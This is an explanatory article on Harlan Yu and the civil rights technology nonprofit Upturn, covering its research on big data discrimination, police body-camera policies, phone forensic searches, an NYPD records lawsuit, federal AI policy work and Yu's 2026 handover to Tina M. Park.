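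A study funded by the Department of Homeland Security found that, among people entitled to work, about 2 in every 1,000 citizens, 9 in every 1,000 permanent residents and 54 in every 1,000 other noncitizens got a wrong notice. The report has no comparable figure for how many of them lost pay or jobs. Henderson pointed out that E-Verify had been in development since 1996, drew only on government data and underwent frequent audits. He expected newer commercial systems, which combined data from many sources and faced less scrutiny, to have similar problems.

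In the report's hiring example, the harm could arise even if the data were accurate. Some employers had found that workers with short commutes tended to stay in the job longer. Kenexa, a hiring analytics firm, asked applicants for call-center and fast-food jobs how long their commute would be, and gave lower recommendation scores to those with longer commutes. An employer who followed the scores would be less likely to hire people from poor neighborhoods far from available jobs. Residents of those neighborhoods are disproportionately people of color, so the practice could make it harder for them to work their way out of poverty.

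Robinson, Yu and Rieke accepted that the prediction might be accurate but asked whether using it was fair. An employer could reply that replacing staff is expensive and that commuting time is obviously connected to whether people stay. But Evolv, another hiring firm, refused to count distance in its scores because neighborhoods differ in racial makeup and the practice might violate equal-opportunity rules. They took both accounts from the press and did not measure how many applicants the scores excluded, so their report is more convincing about how the harm could happen than about how often it did.

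### The benefits the report accepted

Henderson wrote that big data "can and should" bring people greater safety, economic opportunity and convenience. He thought it could also expose discrimination and make important decisions clearer and more objective. The report gives the census as a long-standing example. Its figures help determine where money for Medicaid, public housing and schools goes, so civil rights groups want the count to be complete.

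Henderson and the authors were also hopeful about police body cameras. That August, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, had shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, and witnesses disagreed about what had happened. In Rialto, California, complaints against the police fell 88 percent after the department gave cameras to half of its 54 uniformed officers. The authors called such evidence anecdotal, because nobody had yet studied the cameras systematically, and said departments would need careful rules for using them.

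They were less sure about a proposal to add phone and utility bills to credit reports. As many as 70 million Americans had no credit score, or a lower one than their full financial history would justify. The Policy and Economic Research Council, an industry-funded research group, argued that counting these payments would help most people, particularly those on low incomes. The National Consumer Law Center replied that poor households sometimes put off a utility bill because state rules protect them from being disconnected, and that reporting those late payments would damage their credit.

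The authors thought some strong evidence supported the industry's side, but civil rights groups had not been able to reproduce the industry's studies because much of the underlying data was proprietary. The authors asked for more transparency before lenders made the change. They also warned that employers and landlords use credit reports too, so a change that helped someone get a loan might hurt their chances of getting a job or an apartment.

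### A new name and nonprofit status

According to InfluenceWatch, the firm took the name Upturn in 2015, while it was expanding. Upturn's history page doesn't mention the change. InfluenceWatch cites that page and a 2017 encyclopedia entry, so the date probably comes from the encyclopedia.

Upturn says it became a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the US tax status for charities, in 2017. InfluenceWatch lists September 1 as the day the exemption took effect. According to the tax filings InfluenceWatch summarizes, Upturn took in $3.8 million in 2018, nearly all of it in contributions, and reported no income from services. The next year it took in just under $1 million and spent almost $1.2 million. Multi-year grants may explain much of the drop in revenue.

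Luminate, a philanthropic organization interested in people's rights over data, was an early funder of Upturn. In *Promoting equity and justice in digital technology*, Salmana Ahmed writes that Luminate first gave Upturn a grant in 2016 to study how the public could scrutinize and help govern automated decisions. Upturn produced a report on how people had evaluated automated decision systems. Luminate later gave it $750,000 over three years as core funding, which supports an organization as a whole.

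Ahmed's undated article says only that the larger grant began "last August". August 2018 would fit the jump in contributions to Upturn that year, but the totals do not show who gave the money. MacArthur's $750,000 grant in 2020 was separate.

### Yu's title and Robinson's departure

The available sources do not establish when Yu became executive director. When Upturn (2025) announced his departure, it credited him with leading the organization for "nearly 15 years," which goes back to its founding. *Harlan Yu*, a biography on the website of the nonprofit FrameWorks Institute, where he is a board member, says he was executive director until 2026 but not when he started. He may not have held the title from the beginning. InfluenceWatch describes Robinson as a managing director until he left, and Rieke as another in 2019, which suggests that several people shared the management.

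Robinson left in 2020, according to InfluenceWatch, but the Upturn history page it cites does not mention his departure, so the year is uncertain. By 2021 he was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. His other posts have included visiting scientist at Cornell, where he researched algorithmic decisions, and faculty director of Apple University. He joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in May 2023, according to The Org. He was its head of policy planning and, as of 2026, worked with its Safety Systems team.

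## Leading Upturn: policing, automated decisions and the 2026 handover

Yu was one of Upturn's principals when he testified to the Philadelphia City Council in March 2017. By that December, Upturn had become a nonprofit and Yu was its executive director. Upturn's dated list of publications, *Our Work*, shows that he wrote mainly about policing and, later, federal technology policy. His colleagues did most of the research on hiring, housing, credit and public benefits.

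### Grading body-camera policies

In their 2014 civil rights report, Yu and his co-authors were hopeful about police body cameras, provided that departments adopted careful rules. In May 2015 he coordinated civil rights principles for the cameras. The principles were endorsed by 34 organizations, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Upturn and The Leadership Conference then graded police departments' written policies against those principles.

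*Police Body Worn Cameras* (2015), the first scorecard from The Leadership Conference and Upturn, evaluated 25 departments' policies on eight criteria. The researchers checked whether each policy was public, limited officers' discretion over when to record, and protected the privacy of people on camera. They also looked for rules on officers watching footage before writing reports, on deleting old footage, on preventing tampering and misuse, on showing footage to people who file complaints, and on face recognition and other biometric searches.

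By December 2017 the scorecard covered 75 departments. The Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs* gives the main results:

- No department always required officers to write their reports before watching the footage. Thirteen had some restriction, mostly after serious uses of force.
- Four expressly let people who filed misconduct complaints see all the relevant footage.
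- Seven put any limit on using face recognition with the cameras.
- Eleven deleted unneeded footage within six months.

Yu said in 2016 that the goal was to help departments improve, according to The Leadership Conference's *Scorecard of 50 Local Police Body Camera Programs Shows Nationwide Failure* (2016). Of the 51 departments the researchers regraded in 2017, 18 had made minor improvements, 26 had the same scores and seven had made their policies worse. The scorecard covered only written rules, not whether officers followed them.

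Yu became more critical of the cameras during 2017. When Axon, the largest seller of police body cameras, offered free cameras to every officer in the country, he argued that this encouraged departments to adopt them before working out the rules. He and his colleague Miranda Bogen filed an objection in federal court to New York's proposed camera policy. That December he and Malkia Cyril of the Center for Media Justice published the article "The Benefits of Police Body Cams are a Myth". They wrote that the cameras "mirror the power and the interests of the police" and would change little without deeper reforms and real community oversight.

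### Should officers watch the footage first?

Upturn and The Leadership Conference published *The Illusion of Accuracy* alongside the 2017 scorecard. The report is about officers who watch their footage before writing about an incident. It recommended "clean reporting", in which an officer first writes a report from memory, then watches the footage and files a supplement with any corrections or additions.

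Their main concern was that video can change what a person remembers. A report that an officer writes after watching it is not independent evidence, because it may repeat what the camera recorded and omit what the officer noticed. Yu pointed out that investigators normally ask eyewitnesses what they saw before showing them any footage, and said officers should meet the same standard.

The order also matters legally because, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Connor*, courts judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. If an officer shoots someone who was reaching for a phone, a report written from memory records whether the officer thought it was a gun. An officer who has already watched the video might unconsciously revise that account, or deliberately invent one that fits the recording. Clean reporting can also protect an honest officer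 who missed something that is obvious on video.

Police argue that footage makes reports more accurate. In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum, an organization of police leaders, recommended letting officers watch it first because stress impairs memory and a recording is often more reliable. It also worried that differences between the report and the video could damage a prosecution or unfairly make an officer look dishonest. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues asked 11 officers to write a report on a staged incident from memory and then correct it against their footage. The first drafts averaged 2.63 minor errors and 5.4 moderate ones.

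That study was very small, and clean reporting would let officers correct the same errors in the supplement. The credibility concern is harder to dismiss, because two reports give a defense lawyer a written record of every discrepancy. The Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* advises readers to expect such differences. Stress can distort an officer's perception, and a chest-mounted camera can miss things the officer saw.

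Police practice has since moved toward Upturn's position. In the forum's 2023 survey of 156 agencies, 56 percent let officers watch footage before giving a statement about a critical incident, such as a shooting, down from about 92 percent a decade earlier. The forum now recommends interviewing officers before they watch the footage, but only for critical incidents, while Upturn wanted clean reporting for all incidents. The Major Cities Chiefs Association still favored watching first in May 2024. The survey does not show whether Upturn's work contributed to the change.

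### The letter to Axon's ethics board

In April 2018 Axon set up a board to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was not developing face recognition but had it "under active consideration", according to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*. Upturn, The Leadership Conference and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology wrote to the new board, joined by 41 other groups.

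Their letter called real-time face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical to deploy". They argued it would discourage people from exercising their rights to free speech and association, especially at protests. They also told the board its work would have no legitimacy unless it centered the views of people in the most heavily policed communities. Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade* quotes Yu as saying the groups wanted to "draw a bright ethical line". He added that Axon should not build the feature just because it was technically possible.

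After a year of meetings and research, the board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras, and was particularly concerned about unequal accuracy across racial, ethnic and gender groups. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The coalition got the result it wanted, but on narrower grounds. Better accuracy would answer the board's objection but not the coalition's point about protests, which would apply even to a perfect system. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that match faces against a watch list.

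### How police search phones

*Mass Extraction* (2020), Yu's most detailed policing study, examines mobile device forensic tools, which police use to extract and search the contents of a phone. Yu wrote it with Logan Koepke, Emma Weil, Urmila Janardan and Tinuola Dada. It explains that a search has two stages, extraction and analysis.

An investigator plugs the phone into a computer running the software. The simplest automated method retrieves what the phone's owner can see, such as messages, contacts and photos. A deeper method also copies files and databases that are normally hidden. The most thorough method copies the storage bit by bit, which can recover deleted files that haven't been overwritten. Some tools also copy the phone's saved logins and use them to download email, backups and years of location history from online accounts.

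The investigator can then search everything by keyword, put messages from different apps on one timeline, plot the owner's movements on a map, or find every picture of a particular face. The software can also check whether several phones were ever in the same place.

Locked phones are harder to search, but the tools can exploit security flaws or guess passcodes to get in. In 2018 the cryptographer Matthew Green estimated that guessing an iPhone passcode would take at most 13 minutes for four digits, 22 hours for six and 92 days for eight. iPhones released later that year made guessing much slower. Even a locked phone leaves some data unencrypted so that it can receive calls and sound alarms after a restart. Police could pay Cellebrite, a leading vendor, about $1,950 to get into a difficult phone.

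### What the records showed

Starting in February 2019, the team sent more than 110 public-records requests to police departments, sheriffs, prosecutors, state agencies and forensic laboratories. It asked what they had bought, how often and in what cases they used it, and what rules they followed. The replies came to more than 12,000 pages. Some agencies refused, and the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, quoted a fee of more than $700,000. The researchers filled some gaps with spending and grant databases. For example, Cincinnati's police rejected the request, but city data showed that they had paid more than $100,000 to vendors of these tools.

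The team identified at least 2,000 of the more than 18,000 agencies nationwide as having bought the tools. These buyers were in all 50 states and Washington, DC. Each of the 50 largest police departments had bought the tools or had easy access to them. Many agencies without their own equipment could use a larger department's or an FBI laboratory's.

Only 44 agencies disclosed how much they used the tools, and together they had logged at least 50,000 extractions between 2015 and 2019. Upturn concluded that state and local police had carried out hundreds of thousands nationwide. That is plausible given how many other agencies had the tools, but the 44 were not a random sample, so the national figure is only a rough estimate.

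Police used the tools to investigate murder and child sexual abuse, but also shoplifting, graffiti, car crashes and public intoxication. In one case, officers sought to search two phones after an undercover purchase of $220 worth of marijuana. In another, they seized four phones after a dispute over $70 at a McDonald's. Drug offenses were often among the most common categories, and Dallas police logged more searches for them than for any other offense except murder.

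Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*, police have generally needed a warrant to search a phone unless the owner consents. The sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, had a warrant for 47 percent of 1,583 extractions of phone data. The rest relied on consent or involved phones whose owners had abandoned them or died. In Atlanta, consent accounted for only about 10 percent of extractions.

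At least 40 of the 81 agencies that answered the requests had no policy on the tools, and only nine had one detailed enough to guide officers properly. The authors thought it highly likely that the searches fell disproportionately on Black and Latino people. They inferred this from racial disparities in arrests, because none of the logs recorded race or ethnicity.

### The recommendations and the police response

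Yu and his co-authors thought the police should not have these tools at all, and wrote that they envisioned a society in which policing and incarceration were obsolete. Since the tools were already widespread, they proposed five measures to reduce their use:

- Ban phone searches based on consent. In one experiment, more than 97 percent of participants handed over their unlocked phones when a researcher asked, although only 14 percent of observers thought a reasonable person would.
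- End the "plain view" exception for digital searches. It lets officers seize evidence of another crime that they come across during a lawful search, but software can bring a phone's entire contents into view.
- Require logs and screen recordings of each search, so that defense lawyers can check whether officers stayed within the warrant.
- Delete irrelevant data within 30 days, and all data if the case ends without a conviction. Seal the remaining data after a conviction.
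- Publish figures at least monthly on how many phones police search, for which offenses and on what legal basis.

Police and prosecutors usually defend the tools by pointing to homicide, sexual violence and child exploitation. They have also complained that encryption keeps them out of phones. Cyrus Vance Jr., then Manhattan's district attorney, wrote in 2015 that new phones were making the law "insufficient to protect public safety", as quoted in Lawfare. The study showed that police often get in anyway. One investigator had extracted data from 25 of 33 phones with the tools in his own laboratory.

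In Rochester, New York, the police chief told the city council that officers would use a new tool only for the most violent crimes, and that the need for a judge's approval would keep it out of marijuana cases. The warrant applications in the study cast doubt on the claim about marijuana cases. The council approved the purchase unanimously, although everyone who submitted comments opposed it.

Some defenders of broad searches argue that suspects can hide evidence anywhere on a device. The authors replied that people have far less freedom to rename and move files on phones than on computers. That addresses deliberate hiding, but someone arranging a drug sale might use any of several messaging apps, so officers can have good reason to search more than one. The study also did not measure how often searches produced useful evidence, so it is hard to judge what the police would lose under a ban.

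Yu presented the findings to defense lawyers in May 2021. Koepke, Weil and Dada used the research in court briefs in Pennsylvania and Connecticut, and in a federal appeal, *United States v. Morton*. There they disputed the government's claim that the tools had to extract everything on a phone. The study had described software that let an investigator select data by type and date range.

### The suit against the New York police

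New York's police department was one of the agencies that refused Upturn's request. It first said it could not find matching records. After Upturn appealed, it said the request was too vague and the records were exempt from disclosure. Upturn sued on December 23, 2019, represented for free by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The Manhattan district attorney's office had complied with a similar request, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Upturn, Inc. -against- New York City Police Department* (2020).

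During the case, Upturn narrowed its request, and the department agreed to release its total number of searches for 2018 and 2019, a list of the offenses involved, and the vendors and price quotes for its purchases. The two sides still disputed whether the department had to disclose how many searches related to each offense and which products it had bought.

Judge Eileen Rakower of the New York Supreme Court rejected both demands on April 6, 2021, in *Matter of Upturn, Inc. v New York City Police Dept*. The department said it did not track searches by offense, and she held that the law did not require it to compile new statistics. She also held that naming the products could reveal trade secrets and interfere with investigations. Grayshift, which made the iPhone-unlocking tool GrayKey, had opposed disclosure, although Upturn said the department had already released a contract that named a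 Grayshift product. The judge dismissed the suit and refused to award Upturn its legal costs.

The department had refused to provide any records, but the suit got it to promise some. Without a count for each offense, though, the public could not tell whether New York's police used the tools mainly for serious crimes, the question the national study had raised.

### Research by Yu's colleagues

Aaron Rieke, who had worked with Yu on the 2014 report, led much of Upturn's research on automated decisions. In 2018 he and Bogen examined hiring software and warned that it would be biased unless employers took active steps to prevent this. They then worked with academic researchers on an experiment that showed Facebook could skew the delivery of job and housing ads by race and gender even when advertisers chose a broad audience. Another experiment showed that removing demographic information from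 a Facebook ad-targeting tool did not necessarily make its results unbiased, because other data can reveal similar patterns.

Koepke and David Robinson, who left Upturn around 2020, studied software that predicts whether defendants will miss court or commit crimes if released before trial. They warned that such tools rely on past data and may overstate the risk after bail reforms reduce it. Natasha Duarte and Dada worked on eviction records, which can keep tenants from renting a home even if they won their case. They urged Washington, DC, to seal the records as soon as a landlord files.

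Weil, Emily Paul and Miriam Osman contributed to Upturn's later work on public benefits. In 2022 Upturn, Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program launched a website to help advocates challenge faulty benefits software. In October 2025 Osman, Paul and Weil published a study of the algorithms that four states and Washington, DC, used to decide who qualified for Medicaid home care. They concluded that officials used these algorithms to control spending and access rather than to meet people's needs.

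### Federal AI policy

Yu drew on this research when he lobbied the federal government. In July 2021 Upturn, the ACLU, The Leadership Conference and other groups wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to urge it to make the Biden administration's commitment to racial equity part of its AI priorities. Yu, Rieke and Duarte prepared the letter and three memos, which asked federal agencies to address technology's role in hiring, housing and financial discrimination.

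The science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It included protection against algorithmic discrimination, but it was not binding. Yu had also answered the office's request for information on biometric technology in January 2022. In one of his clearest statements about the risks of such technology, he and Paul wrote that data-driven systems used by powerful institutions "often mirror and exacerbate historical racial and economic disparities".

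In March 2023 Yu and Koepke asked the government to tell companies when they could collect or infer data such as race to test for discrimination, and to give guidance on searching for less discriminatory models. Koepke and several academic co-authors explained the reasoning in a paper that October. There are almost always several models that perform equally well on a given task, and they can affect groups differently. If two models predict loan defaults equally well but one rejects fewer Black applicants, a lender can choose that one without losing accuracy. The paper argued that companies making decisions about credit, jobs and housing should have a duty to look for such alternatives.

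Yu joined a meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris in July 2023. On August 7, Upturn and four other organizations, including the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society, wrote to President Biden and Harris about the administration's forthcoming executive order on AI. They asked the administration to keep civil rights protections central and to advance testing for discrimination. The letter doesn't name individual authors, but Upturn lists it among Yu's work on his biography page.

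Biden signed the order that October. It directed the Justice Department to bring together federal civil rights offices to discuss discrimination by automated systems. Upturn and other groups sent the department detailed recommendations. In December Yu and Koepke commented on draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The White House budget office finalized the rules in March 2024.

Much of this policy did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration replaced the budget office's rules that April. The same month, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, which cover practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Those rules were an important legal basis for asking companies to look for less discriminatory models.

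### The 2026 handover

On October 8, 2025, Upturn announced that Yu planned to step down in June 2026. Yu said the struggles Upturn was engaged in now felt "pivotal to protecting the safety and dignity of our communities". Steven Renderos, an Upturn board member and the executive director of MediaJustice, praised him for giving every staff member a sense of ownership over the organization's future.

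Upturn (2026) named Tina M. Park as Yu's successor on April 17, and she started on May 11, slightly earlier than planned. Park is a sociologist with a doctorate from Brown University. She had led inclusive research and design at the Partnership on AI, where she developed resources to help AI practitioners involve the public ethically. She had also contributed to a project at the Distributed AI Research Institute and studied how the insurance industry affects AI. Yu said her values were "rooted in the communities most affected by the material harms of technology".

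Yu now sits on the US board of the FrameWorks Institute. Neither its biography of him nor Upturn's mentions a new full-time job. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists him as a non-residential fellow, but the same page still calls him Upturn's executive director, so the fellowship may also have ended.
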